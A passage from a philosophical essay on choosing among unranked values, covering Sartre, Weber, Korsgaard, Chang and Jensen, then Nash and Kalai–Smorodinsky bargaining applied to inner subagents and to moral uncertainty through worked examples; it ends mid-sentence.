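Dai also asked what choosing a direction would involve in practice. Philosophers have described several ways a person can take charge of such a choice, and they disagree about how much the person must settle.

### When the rules give no answer

Jean-Paul Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism is a Humanism*, described a pupil who asked for his advice during the German occupation of France. The pupil's father was a collaborator, and the Germans had killed his brother in 1940. He could stay with his mother, who had nobody else, or try to reach England and fight with the Free French. If he stayed, he would certainly help her. If he left, he would be acting for a cause far larger than one woman's happiness, but he might spend the war in a Spanish camp or filling in forms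 in an office.

Sartre thought no rule could settle whether his pupil should stay with his mother or leave to fight. Christian teaching required the pupil to love his neighbor, but did not establish whether his mother or his fellow fighters had the stronger claim. Kant's rule was to treat people as ends and never merely as means. If the pupil stayed, he would be using the men who fought on his behalf, and if he left, he would be using his mother. The pupil suggested following his strongest feeling. Sartre answered that the pupil could not measure his love for his mother beforehand, because only staying with her would prove that it was strong enough to keep him there.

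Asking for advice would not relieve Sartre's pupil of the choice either. Some priests supported the Resistance and others collaborated, so anyone choosing a priest to consult would already know roughly what advice to expect. Sartre told the pupil he was free and had to choose. The same reasoning applies to Marta, who could have found another formula with a different number in it.

Sartre therefore agrees with Fallenstein about formulas, but he requires much less than a direction. The pupil has to go or stay, but he does not have to decide how many months of fighting would justify a month of his mother's grief, or what he would do if he had a sister at home. If he stayed for a year and then left, he would simply have made a second choice.

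Charles Taylor raised a serious objection to Sartre's account. If the pupil's choice created the values at stake, he could escape the dilemma by declaring that his mother had no claim on him. He obviously can't, which is why the story is moving. His choice may settle what he does, but both claims existed before he chose, and he can misjudge their importance.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) contrasted two attitudes to political action. A politician with an ethic of conviction does what is right in itself and does not take the blame for the results. One with an ethic of responsibility answers for the results he could have foreseen. Weber gave the example of a revolutionary trade unionist whose campaign will predictably strengthen his opponents and make life harder for workers. If he follows an ethic of conviction, he will blame these results on the world's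 injustice or other people's stupidity.

Weber did not think anyone could add up consequences with fixed weights. He told the students that no system of ethics could establish when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. He thought a politician needs passion and a sense of proportion, and then has to live with the consequences. He also admired the person who feels the full weight of those consequences and at some point still refuses to go further. In his view the two attitudes complement each other, and someone with a true calling for politics has both.

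So Weber asks for a judgment on each occasion, followed by a willingness to answer for it. This requires some continuity, since a minister who valued peace most on Monday and national honor most on Tuesday could hardly answer for the week's decisions as a whole. But the minister could be consistent enough for Weber without having ranked every possible combination of the two.

### What makes a person one agent

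Christine Korsgaard thinks that a person's choices must fit together to count as the choices of one agent. In *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*, which he wrote as an undergraduate, Joe Carlsmith set out her argument and looked for a gap in it. Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To act for a reason, they must then follow a principle that would also apply on other occasions. If Marta paid for the clinic on an urge this morning, and this committed her to nothing on any similar morning, nothing would distinguish her from the urge. Over time she would be what Korsgaard calls "a mere heap" of unrelated impulses.

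Korsgaard asks for more than Sartre does, because a principle applies beyond the present decision. But her moral principles only rule out some actions and leave many permissible ones unranked. She thinks people choose among these by relying on their "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as parent, artist or citizen. Marta might be both a former nurse and a teacher's daughter, and each identity gives her reasons to favor one of the plans.

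Korsgaard also holds that people are free to give up any of these identities. Carlsmith asks what could guide them in choosing between two that are morally permissible. Sometimes another of their identities can, as when a journalist becomes a novelist. But suppose a young man from an atheist family reads a passage from Matthew's gospel and wonders whether to become a Christian. He cannot decide by consulting his atheism, because that is what he has begun to doubt. Better information might help him, but it is not always enough. A businessman who knows more about poverty than a social worker can still wonder whether he ought to care about it as she does. Carlsmith concludes that Korsgaard cannot explain such choices unless she weakens her claim that identities are voluntary.

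Being one agent therefore does not determine the weights, and it may not require them. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard takes up Plato's comparison of a person to a city. A city acts when its citizens decide something by the procedures in its constitution. If the strongest faction seizes the treasury, only that faction has acted. Dai could welcome the implication that someone who settles their inner conflicts by a procedure they accept is acting as one agent, even if the procedure is a kind of bargaining.

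Harry Frankfurt also asked what makes a desire a person's own. Someone addicted to a drug may want the drug and also want not to act on that desire. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he argued that people make a desire their own by deciding in its favor without reservation. In his view, people who are divided about which desires to endorse are in a sense divided against themselves.

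A wholehearted person can still have competing desires. In an earlier paper, Frankfurt described someone who wants to go to a concert and to see a film on the same evening. Both desires are welcome, and if the concert is sold out, the person can happily go to the film. A man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success but, out of jealousy, also wants to injure him is in a different position. If he misses the chance to offer congratulations, he does not injure the acquaintance as the next best thing. He has to decide whether the jealous desire should count at all.

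Marta is like the person choosing between the concert and the film. She can be wholehearted about both reading and health without knowing how many readers are worth a long life. Frankfurt did not ask anyone to rank everything they cared about. He expected wholehearted commitments to last, but he thought a wholehearted person could listen to reasons for changing their mind.

David Velleman doubts that people should aim at wholeheartedness even in this limited sense. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks the man's trouble came from trying to disown the hatred, and that he would have been better off admitting he felt both. If Velleman is right, someone who resolves an inner conflict by simply choosing one side may lose touch with something they still care about.

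### Reasons that a commitment creates

Ruth Chang answers Dai's question most directly. She thinks that committing oneself is a distinct activity that itself affects what one has reason to do. In Chang's view, Nina's two careers are on a par, so the reasons she already has do not settle her choice. Nina could toss a coin, but that would give her no new reason for either career. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang argues that Nina can also commit to one of them. If Nina puts herself behind the value of a life in music, that value becomes a stronger reason for her, and she then has most reason to join the orchestra.

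Chang contrasts this with the more familiar views of Sartre and Korsgaard. She thinks Sartre avoids the question of how people could create reasons, because he denies that there are any genuine reasons. Against Korsgaard, she argues that people need a further reason to obey a requirement to choose in a certain way. On Chang's view, people discover most of their reasons, and a commitment adds to these when they do not settle the choice. Nina could not make cruelty worthwhile by committing to it, because the reasons against cruelty are not on a par with the reasons for it.

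One might doubt that a reason can bind Nina if she can abolish it at will. Chang replies that other reasons are fragile too. Suppose someone has a passion for philosophy, would live well as a philosopher and has committed to being one. A long depression could destroy all three reasons to continue in philosophy. A person can also get rid of a passion on purpose, for example by spending time with environmental campaigners until their cause replaces it. Chang thinks that even if a pill could do this in a moment, the passion would still give the person real reasons until they took the pill.

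The comparison works better for depression than for laziness. Someone who has committed to exercising every morning can withdraw the commitment on the first cold morning, which is when they need it. Thomas Hobbes argued similarly in *Leviathan* that anyone who can bind himself can release himself, and so is not bound. Someone who makes a promise to another person needs that person's agreement to be released. This may be why Dai recognized a responsibility to keep his promises to others but none to choose a direction for himself.

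Chang's commitments also do not add up to a single ordering. She denies that one option can be better than another overall, without reference to some more specific value, and she calls being rational "a fragmented affair". If Nina commits to music, that settles her choice between two jobs, but not how she should divide her savings between a music school and a hospital. Chang even says that standard forms of decision theory are mistaken about what rationality is.

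She does agree with Fallenstein that people should not leave such choices to a calculation. She proposes that designers build AI systems to recognize when options are on a par and hand those decisions to a human. The system would still decide by formula whenever one option was better, so her position is more moderate than Fallenstein's.

Chang applies the same idea to judges. When the legal reasons on each side are on a par, she thinks, a judge can make a ruling for the plaintiff correct by committing to some consideration that favors the plaintiff. Nina only has to live with her own commitment, but the defendant has to live with the judge's, and might reasonably ask why the judge did not commit to a consideration on the other side.

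### Keeping score for other people

The economist Michael Jensen thought managers needed a single goal to be properly accountable to anyone. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), he argued against the view that a company should serve all its stakeholders, including investors, employees, customers and neighbors, without ranking their interests.

Suppose a company can gain market share by lowering its prices. Its profit would be $8 million with 20 percent of the market, $10 million with 30 percent, and $7 million with 40 percent. Profit and market share rise together up to 30 percent, but beyond that the manager can increase one only by reducing the other. A manager told to maximize both cannot do so, and can excuse almost any result by pointing to whichever of the two has improved. Jensen concluded that managers with several goals and no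 stated trade-off cannot make a principled decision, and that nobody else can judge how well they have done. He suspected that some managers liked stakeholder theory for this reason.

His solution was to judge every decision by its effect on the long-run market value of the company. Managers would still have to treat employees and customers well, because a company that neglected them would lose value. But managers would know when to stop spending on one group and start spending on another.

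Jensen's logic supports having a single score more strongly than it supports making that score market value. He accepted that a company could combine several measures in one function, as long as it specified the trade-offs. His preference for market value depended on a separate economic argument that society does best when companies maximize their value, at least where there are no monopolies and no costs, such as pollution, that fall on outsiders. Marta's charity has no market value, but her trustees could publish a weight of 5 and judge her by it.

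Accountability does not always require a complete score, either. If the manager in the example ended up with 15 percent of the market and a profit of $6 million, the company would be worse off on both measures than it could have been, and anyone could point this out without specifying how to trade one against the other. A board can also set a minimum for one goal and ask the manager to do as well as possible on the other. Or it can require the manager to explain a decision in advance, so that the board can later compare the explanation with what happened.

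A single score can leave room for excuses too. Nobody can observe a company's long-run value directly, so a manager who has lost money for five years can always say that the benefits are still to come. An observable score creates a different problem, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed in 1991. If a school pays teachers according to test results, they have a reason to neglect curiosity, creativity and anything else the tests do not measure.

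Chang would give companies a different rule. She wants them to keep pursuing profit, partly because nobody elected their executives to solve social problems. But she thinks many of their decisions, such as which paper to buy, are between options that are on a par. In those cases, an executive could commit the company to reducing greenhouse gases and buy bamboo paper. Jensen would presumably ask who checks that the options were on a par, since an executive with a favorite cause has a motive to think so.

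His argument is strongest when someone spends other people's money and those people cannot follow each decision. It gives Marta a good reason to state her weights publicly, but gives Nina none, because she has no shareholders.

### Choosing a procedure and owning the result

Suppose that instead of taking her weight from a website, Marta had asked fifty local families how many new readers they would consider as important as one long life. Suppose too that she had asked them before working out any scores, and had used the median answer, 5. The number is the same, so plan B wins again. But this time she has let a formula settle the trade-off without evading anything, because she can tell the pupil why she asked the families and admit that she decided to rely on them.

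Fallenstein could point out that no law of rationality required Marta to ask those families, or to use the median instead of the average. If she had asked only the clinic's patients, the number might have been 8. Marta does have to choose the procedure, so she cannot hand over the whole task. But someone who picks a weight directly is also choosing a procedure. If Marta had chosen 5 because it felt right, the feeling might have come from a newspaper story about the clinic.

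Handing over part of a decision can be the more responsible choice. If Marta's sister works at the clinic, Marta has good reason to distrust her own sense of how much the clinic matters. A judge in that position would step aside, and nobody would call that dodging responsibility.

Dai plans to try various methods and see whether one works, but he might keep rejecting methods until he finds one that supports what he already wanted. That method would then add only an air of authority. He could guard against this by writing down beforehand which results would make him give up a method and which would make him change his mind. But he should keep the right to reject a result, because having followed a procedure would not excuse a monstrous conclusion.

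Taking responsibility for a choice does not require a complete ordering either, though Carlsmith and Balasubramanian suggest a reason to think it does. They describe every choice as "taking a stance" that expresses a person's values and beliefs, whether intentionally or not. Suppose the cellist thinks there is a 30 percent chance that late practice will anger her neighbors, and she practices anyway. If she is maximizing expected utility, their anger can matter to her at most about 3.3 times as much as a good rehearsal, because 0.3 times 3.3 is about 1. On this view, she already has weights, whether or not she admits it.

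But the calculation works only if she practiced because she preferred to. She may have been unable to rank the two options and just picked one, as Nina could with her two jobs. In that case her choice doesn't reveal an exchange rate, though it is still her choice. She can tell an angry neighbor, without blaming anyone else, that she couldn't decide whose interests mattered more, that she chose to play, and that she is sorry about the noise, though the neighbor might not find this answer very satisfying.

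Fallenstein's point still partly holds when choices accumulate. If Marta decides afresh each year without a weight, after ten years her grants will have favored either reading or health to some degree, and she may never have noticed which. She is responsible for that pattern even though she did not plan it. To take responsibility for it, she has to look back at her decisions from time to time and ask whether she can defend them together, which she can do without ranking every plan that might have come up.

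### Responsibility for the whole world

Fallenstein wanted people to choose a direction to steer the world in. Ben Hoffman, in *Against responsibility*, thinks people who feel responsible for the world do a lot of harm. He was writing in 2017 about effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

He argues that people who take responsibility for something try to control it, so those who take responsibility for everything will try to control everything. They start with themselves, and come to feel that their money is not really theirs because the price of a cup of coffee could feed a poor family for a day. Then they apply the same reasoning to other people's money. Suppose Alice gives to a society that cures rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob gives to a charity that prevents malaria. An impartial observer would rather Bob had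 Alice's money. If Bob thinks like an impartial observer, he will agree, and will have no principled reason not to try to get the money from her.

According to Hoffman, some people who think this way feel entitled to deceive and manipulate others for the greater good. Others are paralyzed by the impossible task of weighing every consequence, and look for a leader who will tell them how much is enough. Both groups treat other people as obstacles or tools, and so lose the benefits of trade, honest information and a division of labor. They are also likely to fail, because people with very different goals all have reason to seek power first, and most will never get enough of it to pursue anything else. Their effect on the world will then come from the methods they used to seek power.

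Much of Hoffman's evidence is his own observations, and some of it can be interpreted differently. He criticizes the charity evaluator GiveWell for counting the money it has influenced as a success without subtracting the good this money would have done elsewhere. According to a footnote, GiveWell does examine this in its annual report, and about half of those donations would otherwise have gone to other charities. One reader replied that he was glad to have GiveWell's advice because he was willing to give money but not to spend time studying charities. Another suggested that Hoffman's complaint was about bad calculation, since someone who counted the damage done by deceit and distrust would have good reason to avoid both.

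A duty to improve the world also probably does not make any one person responsible for all of it. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* points out that a choice has consequences only in combination with the choices of many other people. A duty to make things go as well as possible therefore gives individuals no definite share of responsibility until they know something about what the others will do. Hoffman partly agrees, since he complains that if each person is responsible for everything, the same outcomes get counted many times.

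Fallenstein did not claim that anyone is responsible for everything. People can decide what kind of world they want without thinking that they should run it, and they can want other people to be free. Having several unranked goals does not resolve Hoffman's worry either, because money and power are useful for almost any goal.

But the definition of a direction makes the worry harder to dismiss. A direction cannot depend on who is acting, so Bob cannot give special importance to the fact that *he* would be the one taking Alice's money. This is close to what philosophers call negative responsibility. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) explains that this doctrine makes people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they actively bring about.

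Bernard Williams attacked that doctrine with the story of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but badly needs a job. A laboratory that develops such weapons offers him one. If he refuses, it will go to another chemist who will pursue the work much more enthusiastically. Someone who only wants there to be fewer chemical weapons would tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice would cut George off from the convictions that make his actions his own. If so, a person who steers by a direction may lose what Fallenstein wanted people to take responsibility for.

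As with Dai's promises, George could count "George does not make weapons" among the features of a good world. But then everyone who shares his ordering of values must care about his conduct exactly as much as he does, whereas George refuses because he himself would be making the weapons.

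## What happens when a person treats their values as parties to a bargain?

The first approach Wei Dai named for finding out what he valued was to think of himself as a group of subagents and use ideas from bargaining theory, which studies how parties who could all gain from a deal might settle on one. This approach suits him because he has no exchange rate between his values. He would need one to combine them in a weighted sum, but the best-known bargaining solutions don't require it.

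Suppose Ines can take a year's leave from her job. She wants to finish her novel and to help refugees, but she has no idea how much of one is worth how much of the other. She imagines two subagents, a writer and a volunteer. If they can't agree on a plan, she will stay at work and neither will gain anything. Bargaining theorists call this no-deal outcome the disagreement point.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should choose the deal with the highest product of gains over the disagreement point. If a deal gives the writer x and the volunteer y, and they would get d₁ and d₂ without one, Ines should maximize

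(x − d₁)(y − d₂).

Nash derived this formula from four conditions, which *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists. The result must not depend on the scale or zero point of either party's utility function. Parties in the same position must gain equally. No available deal may be a Pareto improvement on the result. Removing options that the parties did not choose must not change the result. This last condition, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from the Independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.

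Because of the first condition, Ines doesn't need an exchange rate. If she measured the volunteer's gains in units a tenth of the size, every product would be ten times as large, so the same deal would still have the largest product.

### Tossing a coin between two plans

Ines has found two programs for her year. A writers' residency near a small refugee center would give the writer a gain of 9 and the volunteer a gain of 1. A post in a refugee camp, with some quiet evenings, would give the writer 1 and the volunteer 9. Both products are 9, so the Nash formula ranks the programs equally.

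If Ines tosses a fair coin between the two options, each subagent's expected gain is 5, and the product of those gains is 25. According to the Independence axiom, a toss between two equally good options is as good as either of them. The Nash formula ranks the toss far above both, so it does not give Ines a direction.

She could try to fix this by calculating the product for each program first and then averaging the products, which gives the toss a score of 9. That rule would be an ordinary utility function and would satisfy Independence. But if a third program offered each subagent a gain of 4, for a product of 16, Ines would choose it over the toss, even though both subagents would expect more from the toss. Harsanyi's theorem implies that only a weighted sum can both satisfy the axioms and respect the subagents' preferences whenever they agree.

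Ines's preference for the coin resembles that of the parent with one car and two children, but including the toss in the outcome does not explain hers. The parent cared how the decision was made, and would not have been equally happy to ask the kindergarten teacher. Ines would accept the teacher, or any other method with even odds, as readily as a coin, because the Nash formula depends only on how much each subagent can expect to gain. She values the probability itself, a kind of preference that Fallenstein rejects in *Why you must maximize expected utility*. A parent's belief that each child had an even chance can be a fact about the world, but the chance itself is not a further fact that anyone can steer toward.

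The formula also makes it hard for Ines to act on the result of the toss. Suppose the coin comes up heads, so Ines should leave for the residency. The residency is now certain and scores 9, while another toss would score 25. If she reapplies the formula after every toss, she will keep tossing and never leave. She has to decide in advance that the first toss is final, much as Nina had to remember which jobs she had turned down.

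### Losing options she did not choose

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. Each party's maximum gain is the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. Their solution is the best deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their own maximum gains.

Suppose Ines can divide her year however she likes, and her two subagents' gains always add up to 10. Each subagent could gain at most 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each half of that, 5, and so does the Nash solution. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that the two solutions coincide whenever the parties can compensate each other for any change of plan, for example with money. The best deals then lie along a straight line, and both solutions maximize the total gain and split it equally. Ines's subagents can compensate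 each other with time.

Now the refugee charity tells Ines that it can use her for at most half the year, so the volunteer can gain no more than 5. Her original plan is still available, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes. The writer could still gain 10, so if the writer gains x and the volunteer gains y, equal shares require x/10 = y/5. Since x and y add up to 10, the writer gets about 6.7 and the volunteer about 3.3, or two-thirds of the maximum each. Ines would cut her work with refugees from six months to four because she had lost the option of working there longer than six months, which she had not planned to do anyway.

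This reversal is incompatible with having a single direction. Both plans were available before and after the charity's message, and neither changed, so a ranking that puts the equal split first one day and second the next depends on which other options are available.

The change is defensible when the parties are people. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that the best result a person could hope for affects what they aspire to, and so what they will settle for. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, think this point has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. The point is less convincing for Ines. The refugees need her help as much as before, and it's hard to see why they should get less of it because part of her has lowered its hopes.

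The Nash solution does better here. The product for the equal split is still 25, compared with about 22 for the new plan, so Ines would keep to six months. But this depends on the disagreement point staying fixed. Suppose she had defined it as each subagent's worst result among the plans with no Pareto improvement. After the charity's message, those plans run from a whole year of writing to an equal split, so the worst result is 5 for the writer and 0 for the volunteer. The Nash solution then gives the writer 7.5 and the volunteer 2.5, an even bigger change than Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

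In practice Ines also has to choose between Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, or pick one of the many in between. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a class of solutions with these two at its ends. Stuart Armstrong remarked that neither can really have solved the bargaining problem, since there are two of them.

### When should the parties make the deal?

Armstrong wrote his post about the aircraft carrier, *If you don't know the name of the game*, to argue that both solutions waste opportunities. He accepted them for a single bargain whose terms everyone knows, but preferred fixed weights when there is a series of bargains or the terms are still uncertain. He added that the bargains in a series must be independent. If the first is over a left shoe and the second over a right shoe, the value of winning the second depends on who won the first.

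In the comments, Perplexed answered that Armstrong had not found a fault in either solution. In any single bargain, each solution picks a deal that is also the best under some weight. The result looks wasteful only when judged by what the parties believed before they knew which of them would be offered the carrier. On this view, Armstrong had shown that the best bargain depends on what the bargainers know. Perplexed compared Armstrong's advice to the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should agree on principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", before they know their own place in society.

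Fallenstein defended Nash's solution in particular, using the example of the paperclip and staple maximizers, each of which could make far more of the other's product than of its own. If the two bargain only after the paperclip maximizer has won control of the universe, they have nothing to agree on, because any deal that included staples would mean fewer paperclips.

If the parties bargain before they know who will win, both expect to gain from the pact to make the other's product, and the Nash solution selects it. Fallenstein concluded that the formula was sound and that the parties should apply it once, using their prior beliefs, and then keep to the result.

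Fallenstein compared the winner's position to a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict your choices tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they give you a large sum, but only if they predict that you would have paid them a small sum on tails. The coin lands tails, and they ask you to pay. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss you would have wanted to be a person who pays. Fallenstein's answer was to follow the policy that looked best at the start. Fallenstein was sure that this objection did not refute Nash's solution, but not that the solution was right.

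A person has no obvious starting point for such a bargain. Ines could base it on what she believed this morning, or on what she believed at eighteen, before she had met a refugee or written a page. An early bargain gives her subagents more to trade, because they know less about which of them will be lucky, but it also binds her for longer to judgments she made when she knew less. If she makes one bargain over her whole life, the fungibility theorem implies that some fixed set of weights would have led to the same plan, so bargaining would have been her way of choosing those weights.

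### A parliament of moral theories

Ines also has to decide who the parties to the bargain are. If she divides the writer into a novelist and a poet, there are three subagents, and the ordinary Nash solution gives each a third of the year. The volunteer's share falls from six months to four, although Ines cares about the same things as before. She could prevent this by giving the volunteer as much bargaining power as the other two together, but then she has to decide how much power each of her values deserves.

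A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can use their credences to decide how much weight each theory gets in the bargain. In 2009 Nick Bostrom proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. A small group of delegates can still win the vote on the issue that matters most under their theory if they give up their votes on other issues. In a later version, Toby Newberry and Toby Ord suggested choosing each option with a probability equal to its share of the vote, so that every delegate has something to bargain with and those holding 51 percent of the seats can't ignore the rest.

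Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out what bargaining theory would recommend if the parties were moral theories. They used a version of the Nash solution in which credences are exponents. For two theories with credences p and 1 − p, the person maximizes

(x − d₁)ᵖ (y − d₂)¹⁻ᵖ.

Suppose there are only two options, each theory favors a different one, and the disagreement point is the worst result for both. The solution is then a lottery that picks each theory's favorite with probability equal to the credence in that theory. A good compromise option can replace the lottery. If each theory scores its own favorite 1, the other's favorite 0, and a third option 0.7, the formula selects the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

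The formula also doesn't depend on how a person counts theories. If they divide utilitarianism into two identical versions and split their credence between them, the result stays the same. Someone who follows only the theory they find most probable, however, might switch to a rival after the same split.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare bargaining with maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the most popular approach to moral uncertainty. Each theory gives every option a score, and the person multiplies each score by their credence in the theory and adds up the results. Unlike bargaining, this requires a common scale for the theories. But bargaining has other difficulties, beginning with the disagreement point.

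If Ines's subagents fail to agree, she stays at work. Utilitarianism and common-sense morality "bargain" only metaphorically, so there is no comparable fact about what happens if they fail to agree. The person must choose a disagreement point, and the choice can matter a great deal. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah is awarding a grant and is unsure whether all sentient animals matter or only humans. One of the four proposals is to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals in the hope of finding a migraine treatment. Suppose he gives the two theories equal credence and uses each theory's worst available score as the disagreement point. The products below show the results with and without the rat experiments as an option.

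| Proposal | Score if all sentient animals matter | Score if only humans matter | Product without the rat proposal | Product with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 | | 0 |

Abdullah should fund the eradication of the disease if the rat proposal is unavailable, but give the money to poor communities if it is available, even though the rat experiments are worse than the disease project on both theories. He can avoid this by leaving out options that have a Pareto improvement when he sets the disagreement point. But under that definition, Ines spent three months with refugees instead of the six she had planned. The rival approach has a similar weakness if it puts theories on a common scale by comparing the range of their scores,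 and the same remedy is available. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore consider the two approaches about equal on this point.

### One decision at a time

Their more serious objection is that the result depends on how a person divides up their decisions. Jenny has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to local homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favors killing one person to save two, and strongly favors preventing extinction. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors helping the homeless.

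| Combination | Utilitarian score | Common-sense score |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes both decisions together, the Nash solution is to let the two people die and give the money to preventing extinction. She then follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory, as the delegates in Bostrom's parliament would have arranged. If she takes the decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the average score is 0 under both theories. She also has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and helping the homeless, which scores −9 under both.

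Adding up the scores gives the sensible answer whether the two issues are considered together or one at a time, as long as the theories agree that the issues are separate. A bargainer can be sure of avoiding Jenny's mistake only by considering every decision in life together, which nobody can do. That mistake is the waste Armstrong complained about, and Fallenstein's remedy, making one large bargain in advance, works only for an agent that can foresee what it will have to decide.

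Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also examine the intuition that someone torn between two causes should split their money. Suppose James is 60 percent confident in a theory that favors fighting poverty and 40 percent confident in one that favors animal welfare. Each theory holds that every dollar given to its cause does the same amount of good. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, the Nash solution gives 60 percent of his money to fighting poverty and the rest to animal welfare. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would give all of it to one cause, unless the two tied.

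The formula rates splitting the money no higher than a lottery with a 60 percent chance of sending everything to fight poverty and a 40 percent chance of sending everything to animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their money would find the lottery equally good. If they would not, their reason for splitting is probably something else, such as a belief that the first dollars given to a cause do more good than later ones. Anyone who believes that can divide their money without bargaining, so the appeal of splitting may not support bargaining.

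Bargaining has a clearer advantage when a theory is very unlikely but would make the stakes enormous if true. Heiyau is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but there are about 10¹⁹ of them. If she multiplies that number by even a tiny credence that they can feel, she may conclude that she should spend almost all her time and money on them. In a bargain, a theory with 1 percent of her credence would usually change her plans only a little.

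This protection also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose Heiyau has 99 percent credence in her main theory. On that theory, giving in to the insect theory would lose 1 unit of value, while a failure to agree would lose 1,001. If a failure to agree is no worse for the insect theory than a win for the main theory, the formula chooses the insect theory's preferred option, because the main theory has so much to lose from a failure to agree.

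Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They think the best reason to resist this conclusion is that maximizing expected choiceworthiness can let small probabilities of huge stakes decide what a person should do, though they are not certain that this is a mistake.

### Giving each theory a budget

Supporters of internal bargaining suggest that a person first divide their money and time among moral theories in proportion to their credence in each. The subagent for each theory can then spend its share as it likes or make deals with the others. If Heiyau has a credence of one in a million that insects suffer, the insect theory gets a millionth of her resources, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Someone with a 10 percent credence that they must give away nearly everything they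 own would give away about a tenth of it, perhaps a bit more.

This also supplies the missing disagreement point, since each subagent can spend its own share if there is no deal. James would divide his money 60 to 40 without a formula. Deals become worthwhile when the subagents would otherwise work against each other. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a view that favors building a dam and one that favors a campaign to stop it. If each subagent spent its share on its first choice, the money would achieve almost nothing. If both thought a solar farm nearly as good as their first choice, they would agree to fund that instead.

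The proposal is less helpful when a decision can't be divided. Take someone who is 60 percent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 percent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste. A meal that is 60 percent meat would be absurd. Supporters suggest that the subagents could trade over time. The one that sees nothing wrong with meat would give it up now and get its way later on something it cares about more. The person would have to remember the trade and keep their side of it, although nobody else could enforce it. If the subagent with more credence overruled the other, the person would be back to following the theory they find most probable.

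Jenny's choice is harder still, because she may never face another decision important enough to compensate a theory that forbids killing. The budgets are also open to dispute. Under a theory that requires people to give away nearly everything, they are not entitled to keep the other nine-tenths, so dividing the money by credence already assumes that this theory is wrong about who should have it. Someone who finds Heiyau's devotion to insects absurd may accept that assumption, but someone who thinks a small chance of moral catastrophe should weigh heavily will not accept it.

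### Bargaining over a procedure

The parties in these examples know what the others want, but real parties can lie. Suppose Ines's volunteer could convince the writer, falsely, that the volunteer would gain 4 even without a deal, perhaps by claiming that Ines would help refugees at weekends anyway. The disagreement point would move from 0 for each to 0 for the writer and 4 for the volunteer. The Nash solution would then give the writer 3 and the volunteer 7, so the lie would gain the volunteer more than two months of Ines's year.

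Some researchers on artificial intelligence have made this problem central to their account of agents, which they call coalitional agency. On this view, an agent of any size, whether a person, a company or a machine, is a coalition of subagents that partly cooperate and partly compete. Subagents that cannot verify each other's preferences should bargain over a procedure for making decisions rather than over results, and should prefer procedures that nobody can gain from manipulating.

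One familiar procedure is for one party to cut a cake and the other to choose a piece. Ines's writer could divide the calendar into two parts that it values equally, and the volunteer could pick one. Unless it makes a mistake, each gets at least half by its own measure, whatever the other does. A procedure like this also covers situations nobody foresaw, whereas a bargain over results would have to specify what to do in every possible future. For more complicated agents, the proposal combines several procedures. Subagents would trade in a prediction market to settle what the whole agent believes, bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on which values to pursue.

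This is still a sketch, and critics have answered that two agents able to merge completely would want a deal with no Pareto improvement, which in the standard theory means maximizing a weighted sum. The reply is that merging requires a great deal of trust, because a party that handed over all its power could not make sure that the new agent kept counting its interests. That is a serious worry for two companies or two countries. It applies less clearly to Ines, who has one memory and one pair of hands, though on a day when she felt like writing, even she might exaggerate how miserable the camp would make her.

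If Ines's parts are separate enough for the account to apply, the procedure they agree on may have no goals of its own that anyone could state. One could describe what the writer wants, what the volunteer wants and how they settle their disputes, but there might be no single ranking that explains what Ines does. Supporters of coalitional agency see this as a problem. They tentatively hypothesize that idealized bargaining over procedures would often lead to something like the combination of markets, auctions and votes. One could then treat the market prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the vote results as its goals.

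## How can someone act on several value frameworks at once?

Philosophers have proposed several rules besides bargaining for acting under moral uncertainty, and the rules can lead to different answers to the same question. Following one decision through all of them makes the differences easier to see.

Farah has inherited some money and will give it to medical research, to a clinic, or half to each. She has a good idea of what each plan would achieve, but is unsure which of three moral theories is right. On the rescue theory, people who are already ill come first. On the welfare theory, what matters is the total well-being of everyone alive today, and on the future theory, that of everyone who will ever live. For each theory, Farah scores how strong her reasons for each plan would be if that theory were true. Philosophers call this strength the plan's choiceworthiness. The table shows her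 scores, with her credence in each theory in brackets.

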